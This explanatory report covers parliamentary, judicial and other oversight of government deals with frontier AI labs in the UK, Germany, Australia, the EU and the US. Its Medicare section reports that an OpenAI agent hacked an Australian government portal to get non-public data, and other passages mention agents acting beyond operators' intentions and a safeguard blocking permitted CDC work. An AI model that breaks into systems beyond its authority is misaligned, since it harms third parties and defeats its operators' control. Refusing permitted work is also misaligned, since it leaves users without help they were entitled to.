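MPs first criticized the memoranda for being vague. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" within days of its signing, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. She also wanted guarantees that public data would be secure.

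At a Business and Trade Committee session on July 8 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard told Narayan that AISI had been unable to check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it had only interim results from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

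They may both be right, since testers can evaluate a model without completing all their tests. But because the terms are secret, the MPs could not tell whether the short testing period broke an understanding with the labs or was all that AISI had been promised.

Narayan defended the voluntary system by saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States to test the three leading labs' closed models before release, and that AISI had evaluated all their recent core models. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had got such access through a law. He did not rule out a legal requirement, but feared that switching to one could put this "very tenuous" position at risk. He also conceded that Britain could not stop a model's release.

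His argument was reasonable in July, but the following months weakened it. On September 25, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a report that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the labs shared new models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

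The White House dropped the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on the *Telegraph*. Britain kept its access, but an informal request from a foreign government had interrupted it. No vote in Parliament or British law could have prevented this. However, a law requiring labs to submit models before selling them in Britain would give them a reason to refuse such a request, though they might respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere.

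MPs also struggled to question AISI itself. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to AISI's director on September 7 that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). On the same day, Narayan (2026) sent Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, on AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions, including incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers do volunteer some bad news, but MPs cannot question them on the spot about a written statement.

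At the hearing on October 13, former lab employees testified first. The committee then put their warnings to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which was a good way for a committee with few technical staff to test the companies' answers. It questioned AISI's director and senior officials last. However, the four companies sent policy executives, and their listed witnesses include no one who builds or tests models (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

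Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, had been chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI. Onwurah raised the same kind of overlap in a letter of September 4, asking what checks the government had made before letting Matt Clifford stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research-funding agency, while he took a senior job at Anthropic. Clifford also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the OpenAI and Google memoranda are meant to deliver. Questions from MPs are especially useful here because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency.

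*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to see models, require incident reports and halt a release. It says that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, reached much the same view in July and called for a regulator with such legal powers, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

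Ministers' replies have mostly been general. When Byrne wrote in September to ask about the government's approach to regulation, Narayan (2026) enclosed his own newspaper article and said that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on November 30, when the select committee chairs questioned him. He set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He also published a letter from the day before, in which AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

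According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne asked Burnham what he could reveal about his conversations with the labs. Burnham confirmed that he had spoken directly with leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene. In the published exchange, he did not say whether any lab had accepted his principles. Ministers also publish lists of their meetings with outside organizations, but these usually give only a few words about each meeting's subject.

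### Parliament against the five tests

The British Parliament has less access than Congress in most respects. Only the ISC can expect to see classified material, and its remit does not clearly include AISI. Any committee could ask ministers for the testing terms, but would get them only if ministers chose to share them. The memoranda are already public.

Committees can act quickly once they know about a problem. The October hearing came less than three weeks after reports of the White House's request. But ministers do not have to tell committees in advance, and in the Afghan case the committees heard nothing for almost two years.

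Britain has unusual expertise in AISI, which can test frontier models itself but works for ministers. Parliamentary committees depend on AISI to explain its findings, and this summer one committee waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The NAO reports to Parliament, so it does not have this conflict, but it specializes in spending rather than model safety.

The main strength of British committees is informing the public. Their hearings are usually open, and they publish transcripts and their letters. Maynard could therefore publicly challenge Narayan's claims about AISI's testing, whereas a member of a congressional intelligence committee who heard similar claims in a classified briefing could not discuss them publicly. The ISC gives up much of this advantage in return for its access.

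No committee can change or cancel an agreement. Parliament as a whole could pass a law giving AISI a right to test models, and the November report recommends ways to fill that gap. The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its formal response is due in mid-January 2027.

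## How do Germany, Australia and the European Union scrutinize such deals?

British MPs usually learn about an agreement after ministers have signed it. In Germany, a parliamentary committee votes on large defense contracts before they are signed. Australia's Senate can order ministers to hand over documents, and European Union law gives the public a right to request them.

### Germany: a vote before the signature

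The budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, must approve any defense purchase above €25 million. The limit was originally 50 million Deutschmarks, so inflation has brought purchases that are smaller in real terms before the committee. In August 2025 the head of the military's procurement office reopened the debate over the threshold, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). The government raised some limits for small contracts that summer, but the €25 million rule remained. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* reports that it was still in force in 2026 and cites the Defense Ministry's count of 103 submissions in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion.

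A contract usually takes this path:

1. The procurement office negotiates with the supplier until the contract is ready to sign.
2. The Finance Ministry sends the committee a paper on the purchase. Rapporteurs, members who study a subject for their colleagues, take charge of it. The agenda in the Bundestag's *Die 26. Sitzung des Haushaltsausschusses* (2025), dated six days before the meeting, gives the papers' numbers and the rapporteurs' names.
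3. The rapporteurs question officials, and the Federal Audit Office can advise them. Members read the more sensitive papers in the Bundestag's secrecy office and cannot take copies away.
4. The committee votes in a closed meeting. It can approve the purchase, postpone it or attach conditions.
5. The ministry signs, normally within days.

The army's program to replace its old radios with a digital network shows the committee's leverage. In May 2026 it was uncertain whether members would approve an extra €2 billion for it, according to Table.Media's *D-LBO* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Clears €2.4 Billion for 32,000 Soveron Radios* (2026) reported that they cleared €2.4 billion for the program in June, though this may not have been the same request.

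The Bundestag's Budget Committee rarely rejects a contract, but it does change the terms. When it approved combat drones in February, it capped the contracts at €1 billion each and required a new vote on anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). In June it insisted on competitive bidding for fuel containers, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements, Including F123 Anti-Submarine Systems* (2026).

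At least one contract with an important AI component has gone through this process. In 2023 the Bundestag approved an electronic-warfare system from the Swedish company Saab for 15 Eurofighter jets, with AI software from Helsing, a German defense company. No contract with a frontier lab appears to have reached the committee yet.

A deal worth $200 million, the ceiling of each Pentagon agreement in 2025, would be large enough to go before the committee, but the committee would miss a cheap one. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US agencies for a dollar, and memoranda like Britain's cost nothing. Frontier AI could also be a small part of a big purchase. In 2025 the German military's IT company, BWI, agreed to buy a secure cloud system from Google. A member who approves money for cloud services may not think to ask which AI models will run on them.

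Members also have little time for each contract. Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* describes a single round of approvals that included missiles, a radar satellite system and €21 billion of personal equipment. In a round that large, members could easily overlook a clause on how an AI model may be used.

### The German intelligence panel

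A separate body, the Parliamentary Control Panel, oversees Germany's three federal intelligence services. The Bundestag elects the panel's members, who meet in secret. By law the government must inform them comprehensively about the services' general activities and about events of particular importance. They can demand files, question staff and visit the services, and a permanent representative with his own staff investigates for them. If two-thirds of the members present agree, the panel can publish its assessment of a particular event. A small group from the budget committee approves the services' secret budgets.

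If Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought a lab's model, one group could examine the spending in advance and the panel could later ask how the service used the model. This oversight is weaker when a deal involves another country. In 2015 a Bundestag inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the NSA had given the BND for spying on communications. The government refused, citing its agreements with the United States, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. The government might make the same argument if it received an American model through the NSA.

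### Australia: orders to produce documents

Any Australian senator can propose an order for the production of documents. If the Senate passes it, the minister must table the papers by a set date, which normally makes them public. A minister can refuse by claiming public interest immunity, arguing that disclosure would do the public more harm than good. The Senate can reject the claim, but in practice it relies on political penalties to enforce its orders.

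These penalties sometimes work. In October 2025 the Senate imposed longer question times on ministers until they released a review of public appointments. After the government complied, minister Katy Gallagher moved to end the arrangement, according to the parliamentary record at OpenAustralia (2025).

Australian ministers often refuse Senate orders to produce documents. iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy* reported that the communications minister withheld papers on whether the social media ban was constitutional, because releasing them could weaken the government's position in court. According to The Weekly Source, another minister said an order on aged-care technology covered 130,000 pages, and offered a private briefing instead. The Centre for Public Integrity, a think tank, found that the government complied with only about a third of these orders in its first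 term.

Australia voluntarily published the text of its main agreement with an AI lab, a memorandum with Anthropic, on April 1, the day ministers met Amodei (Australian Government, 2026). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, described it as a statement of Anthropic's intent to support local researchers and work with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

A freedom-of-information request later led to the release of the ministers' briefing for the meeting, the Department of Industry's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). It lists what the government wanted, starting with Anthropic's investment in Australia. Protect Democracy has been unable to get this kind of record from the White House, though a briefing on investment is much less sensitive than a review of unreleased models.

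### The Medicare breach

Neither the memorandum nor the Senate's powers helped Australia with the secret that mattered most in 2026, because only OpenAI knew it.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages:

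| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the security flaw exists |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

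For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a foreign government's system and did not tell that government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

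It was reasonable for OpenAI to check the facts before reporting a hack by its own agent, but the delay left the portal vulnerable to others. The company also decided what to include in the email, and it reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the agent had taken no personal details, and the data it did take has since become public. So the harm was small, but Australia depended on OpenAI for nearly three months to find out whether there was any.

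The government then controlled what the public knew. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to, and Albanese revealed it about two weeks after the email arrived.

### The inquiries that followed

Parliament had already set up a joint committee on AI in August. Altman and Amodei declined to appear, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies sent other executives to the October 6 hearing. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon apologized and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have told the government within days.

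Six days later the committee wrote to Albanese. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading labs and security agencies given early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also asked for a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

The government ran its own rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another raises the idea of making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator, though ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that the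 government had not yet set out the penalties. The legislation is due in 2027.

The government withheld the review itself. Albanese suggested it did so for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is plausible for a report on weaknesses in government networks, but the public cannot tell whether withholding the review also protects officials from embarrassment.

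The Senate got more information from the government than the review did. On November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts. They showed the public that the warning had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### The European Union: a right to documents

The EU has no army and buys few weapons. Its AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and member states can withhold information they consider essential to their security. The European Commission therefore deals with frontier AI companies mainly as a regulator.

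Under a 2001 regulation, any EU citizen or resident can request documents from the EU's institutions, which have 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, defense or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors release. A requester who is refused twice can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. The Ombudsman can inspect the documents but cannot order anyone to release them.

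The EU's freedom-of-information law has revealed some of the labs' lobbying. In 2023, *Time* magazine used it to obtain a paper in which OpenAI had urged officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the planned AI Act. Since 2025, the European Commission's managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, as commissioners already did, which makes it easier for requesters to know what to ask for.

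There appears to be no public Ombudsman finding or court ruling from 2025 or 2026 on the Commission's papers about a frontier lab. The best evidence of how such a dispute would go comes from the pandemic, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive while the EU was buying vaccines. In 2022 the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling of a request for the messages, but this did not get them released. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal of a separate request from *The New York Times*, because the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have the messages. The Commission later said that they could no longer be found. Someone seeking a commissioner's texts with a lab could likewise win in court and still not get them.

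The EU publishes its main voluntary agreement with the labs, the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission released it in July 2025 and lists the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the labs send their detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the public.

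### The three designs and the five tests

| Test | German budget committee | Australian Senate orders | EU document requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good above €25 million, poor for cheap or free deals | Anything the government holds, unless a minister refuses | EU institutions only, with broad exceptions |
| Time | Before signature | Usually after the event | Weeks at best, years in court |
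| Expertise | Strong on budgets, weaker on AI | Open to outside experts once a minister tables the papers | Open to outside experts after release |
| Telling the public | The purchase and the vote, but few terms | Strong | Strong |
| Changing the outcome | Can block or amend a contract | Political pressure only | A court can annul a refusal but cannot change the deal |

Only the German committee can stop a bad clause before it takes effect, but approving a contract makes the committee partly responsible for it. If a lab's model later caused a scandal, ministers could reply that committee members had read the papers, much as the Bush administration pointed to its briefings of congressional leaders on wiretapping. Australian senators who force the government to release a document have no such stake in defending it.

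### How other countries compare

The Government Defence Integrity Index, from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, is the broadest comparison of how countries oversee their militaries. The latest full edition, which appears to be from 2020, covers 86 countries. Researchers score each country from 0 to 100 on dozens of questions about corruption risk, such as whether lawmakers receive full information about secret spending, and reviewers then check the results. The index averages the scores into grades from A to F. In 2020, 62% of countries scored 50 or lower overall, which means a high to critical corruption risk.

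That percentage covers everything from procurement to soldiers' pay, so it does not show how many parliaments can examine secret budgets. The scores also predate nearly all the agreements with frontier labs. Transparency International Malaysia notes that *Unlocking Access*, a later study of access to defense information, used an updated version of the 2020 data for its case studies. Transparency International Defence & Security, the group's defense program, concluded that governments often apply national security exemptions in vague and undefined ways. Even a current score would reveal little about AI, because the index covers money, and a lab's agreement to let a government test its models may not involve payment.

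## What comes out through lawsuits, leaks and company filings?

Much of the American record came from company statements, leaks and lawsuits rather than from committees or information laws. Anthropic announced the June export-control order, a leaked staff memo revealed the government's request to OpenAI, and unnamed people described the review framework to Axios. The fullest account of a negotiation between a government and a frontier lab comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026, to protect its business.

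### Two designations, two lawsuits

On February 27, the day after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a danger that someone will sabotage or tamper with technology the government buys. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic. No other American company has received this label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

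Hegseth formalized the label on March 3 under two laws. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She relied partly on a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, who gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

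Lin ruled for Anthropic again on August 27, this time after reviewing the full record. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, due process and administrative law, but rejected a separation-of-powers claim, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She pointed out that officials were meanwhile discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

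The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2 to 1. In the opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on its own terms.

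| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Latest ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Current state | Government's appeal against the March order still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

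The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the statutes, but they disagree about why the government acted. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling lifts the wider ban. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. It had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

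### What the filings revealed

The lawsuits forced the government to give its reasons. Anthropic first saw Michael's memo on March 19, sixteen days after the designation, and only because it had sued.

The filings also show that negotiations over a new deal reopened old terms. According to Lin's March order, the talks began over putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, but the department wanted "all lawful uses" for every version of Claude. The department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions since March 2025 without objecting, and had granted the company a Top Secret clearance during that time.

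Anthropic was more flexible about its two red lines than its public statements suggested. Michael testified that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He saw this as a demand for a role in military operations, while Lin took it as a sign that Anthropic might waive its limits in particular cases. Both readings are plausible. A commander might well object to phoning a company during a battle, but would have to do so only for the two uses that Anthropic had excluded.

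A second dispute concerned an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the department had misunderstood the exchange. The question itself is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the executive was objecting or just asking.

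The two sides had also come closer to an agreement than either's public statements implied. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

### What a lab controls on a classified network

Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once the military is using Claude on a classified network through a partner's platform, the company cannot access the model, see how people use it, operate monitoring tools or switch it off. Anthropic said it can influence the model only before then, and that the government tests each version before deploying it. Michael did not dispute this in his sworn reply to Lin's court, and the government's lawyer knew of no way for Anthropic to change a model without the department's consent.

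A red line in such a contract therefore works only if the military respects it. If the Navy command in San Diego had used Claude on residents' phone records in breach of its contract, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

If OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety filters, as it says, it has more control over a running model than Anthropic had, so technical control alone is unlikely to explain the designation. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a company would use its influence to resist a lawful order.

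### The government's argument

At a July hearing, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow argued that the government had reason to distrust Anthropic, according to live coverage by Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it, but the Department of War cannot inspect a frontier model the same way. The model also needs regular updates, and each one could contain a restriction that the company has not disclosed. As an example, he said a safeguard in a commercial version of Claude had blocked a permitted use at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that the same problem in combat could kill people.

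Harlow argued that the department has to trust its supplier because it cannot check. He said Anthropic had lost that trust by refusing to allow all lawful uses, questioning an operation and making the negotiations public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

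The government argued that a company that cannot touch a deployed model can still shape the next version. This is a strong point, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it, but it is true of every frontier lab. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, added that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. He also accused the government of changing its story, because it first emphasized control after deployment and turned to training only once Anthropic showed that it had no such control. This is a little unfair, since the government's memo did mention tampering with training data. But the memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the government never backed that up.

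The Pentagon's own conduct is harder to explain. It labelled Claude an urgent danger but kept using it for months.

### What a company risks by speaking out

According to Lin's March order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic within weeks to express fear or confusion about the government's measures. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. Lin thought the measures could cripple the company, and she blocked most of them within a month. Anthropic survived, and its third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on a securities filing. A smaller lab that depended on government work might not have survived long enough to win in court.

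Under Lin's ruling, the government can stop buying from a company that takes a contract dispute to the press, but cannot punish it for speaking. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but let the Pentagon act on the company's refusal to accept contract terms. A lab that refuses a term and publicly explains why will therefore struggle to prove that the government punished it for the explanation. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and risking a designation.

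Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, refusing quietly is as risky as refusing publicly, so a lab that has decided to refuse may still gain by going public. After Anthropic went public, employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, and by late April nobody outside the government had filed one for the Pentagon in the D.C. case. But the ruling makes it safer to accept the Pentagon's terms, and a lab that accepts them has little reason to disclose them.

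Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a narrower threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

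### What a company must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors cannot judge risks that a company hides, so the rules require it to describe its main risks and significant lawsuits and to attach its most important contracts. Investors can sue if the statement is false or misleading about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. SEC staff review drafts and ask questions, which is one reason companies file amendments.

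In June, days after the export-control order, Fortune (2026) discussed government intervention as a risk to Anthropic's planned share sale. In its amended S-1 of November 10, the company disclosed that it had reached its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". Officials reviewing a model would want this kind of information, and Anthropic gave it to investors in a public filing. Axios reported in October that the company had also warned that an FTC investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

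Investors are much less likely to see the text of a government contract. Anthropic's cancelled Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. That is roughly 0.15% of its third-quarter revenue, too little for the rules to require the company to attach the agreement. Even when a company does attach a contract, it can black out immaterial terms that it treats as confidential, and SEC rules forbid it from including classified information. Investors can therefore learn more from an S-1 about what government action could cost a lab than about what the lab has promised the government.

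### Leaks and whistleblowers

Leaks can reveal terms that the parties to a deal have reason to hide. Google and Amazon have supplied Israel's government with cloud computing since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 *The Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked documents that required each company to alert Israel if a foreign court secretly ordered it to hand over Israeli data. The company was to do this by sending Israel a payment based on the dialing code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). The documents also barred the companies from cutting off Israel for breaking their terms of service. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

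Leaks about the American framework have been less precise. Axios, for example, reported an ambiguous limit on employees' access. Sources also choose what to share, and people who work for a lab may prefer stories that help it.

Insiders can sometimes change a deal. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over Nimbus in 2024.

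Resignations have revealed less about government deals. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". Both warned about safety, but neither is known to have disclosed the terms of a government agreement.

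The law gives insiders limited protection. Defense contractors may not punish employees for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about illegality, gross waste or a danger to public safety. This protection does not cover reports to the press, and it has an exception for intelligence agencies' activities. An employee with a classified complaint about an intelligence program can take it to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees. Anyone who gives classified documents to a journalist risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defense.

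The second, wider gap is that whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but a secret contract can be lawful and still alarm the public. An engineer who thinks a clause allowing any lawful use permits too much surveillance may have no violation to report. California's SB 53 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't normally cover a complaint about a contract's terms.

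### Lawsuits, filings and leaks against the five tests

| Test | Lawsuits | Securities filings | Leaks and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal memos and emails, but only on the points in dispute | What matters to investors, and nothing classified | Potentially anything, usually in fragments |
| Time | Weeks for a first ruling, years for a final one | When a company sells shares, then at least quarterly | Sometimes before a deal takes effect |
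| Expertise | Judges rely on evidence from both sides | SEC staff know finance better than AI | Insiders often know the subject well |
| Telling the public | Strong, except for sealed or classified evidence | Strong | Strong, but readers often cannot check the account |
| Changing the outcome | A judge can overturn an order | Investors can react, but the deal stands | Only through public pressure |

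Lawsuits do well on most of these tests, but they mainly expose deals that fail. Google, xAI and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and have no reason to sue over them. Even in Anthropic's case, nobody asked the courts to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance, and Lin said that question was not hers to answer.

People would have a reason to sue when a model analyzes their records, but they rarely find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared NSA surveillance could not sue, because they had not shown that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. Even if they had found evidence, the government could have asked the court to exclude it as a state secret.

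## Which form of scrutiny suits which deal, and what reforms are proposed?

No overseer does well on all five tests.

| Form of scrutiny | Access | Time | Expertise | Telling the public | Changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FOIA requests | Redacted | Late | Outside experts | Strong | Pressure only |
| US intelligence committees | Deep | Early, in law | Few testers | Weak | Strong |
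| Other US committees | Patchy | Mostly late | Limited | Mostly strong | Strong |
| Britain's intelligence committee | Deep, narrow | Late | Limited | Censored | Advice only |
| Other British committees | Ministers decide | After signing | Borrowed | Strong | Advice only |
| German budget committee | Above €25 million | Before signing | Financial | Limited | Veto |
| Australian Senate orders | Unless refused | After signing | Outside experts | Strong | Pressure only |
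| EU document requests | EU bodies only | Weeks to years | Outside experts | Strong | Pressure only |
| Lawsuits | Disputed points | Weeks to years | Rival experts | Strong | Strong |
| Securities filings | Investor risks | Periodic | Financial | Strong | Investor pressure |
| Leaks and the press | Fragments | Sometimes early | Insiders | Strong | Pressure only |

Most deals need at least two kinds of scrutiny, because the overseers that can act before a deal takes effect usually cannot say much about it in public, and those that can publish freely mostly get involved after it is signed. The right combination depends on which part of the deal is hidden.

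### Three deals, layer by layer

OpenAI's contract for the Pentagon's classified networks, dated February 27, 2026, has the fullest public record of any such deal, and its existence was public within a day. Congress could have started asking questions earlier, because a provision by Representative Sara Jacobs called for the Pentagon to brief the House Armed Services Committee on its frontier AI awards by January 1, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The briefing was to cover the awards' scope and objectives, which the Pentagon could describe without disclosing any contract language.

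The armed services committees could have demanded the contract's text on the day it was signed, including the section on oversight that the government later redacted. There is no public sign that they did. Senator Warren sits on the Senate committee, but she still had to write to Hegseth in July to ask for the text. The public got a few clauses from OpenAI within days and a redacted amendment through FOIA in September.

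Anthropic's lawsuits revealed why Pentagon officials rejected the company's limits, but no lawsuit has made them explain why they accepted similar-sounding limits from OpenAI a day later.

The most striking disclosure about what happens under such contracts came from a lawsuit against xAI, not from an oversight body. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement that Grok had contributed to work on the Maven platform that helped the military strike 2,000 targets in four days of the war with Iran. A suitable form of scrutiny for a contract like this is a committee that can see the use limits before signing, followed by publication of everything except operational details.

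The model-review framework is different because the text itself is the main secret. Its existence has been public since Trump's June order. Three labs read a draft in July, and other companies learned the contents on August 4. From July 31 onward, any committee chair with authority over the White House cyber office could have demanded the seven-page text, but none is known to have done so. Five senators asked questions on August 3, and Protect Democracy asked for the text on August 7. Neither had received any of it by early December.

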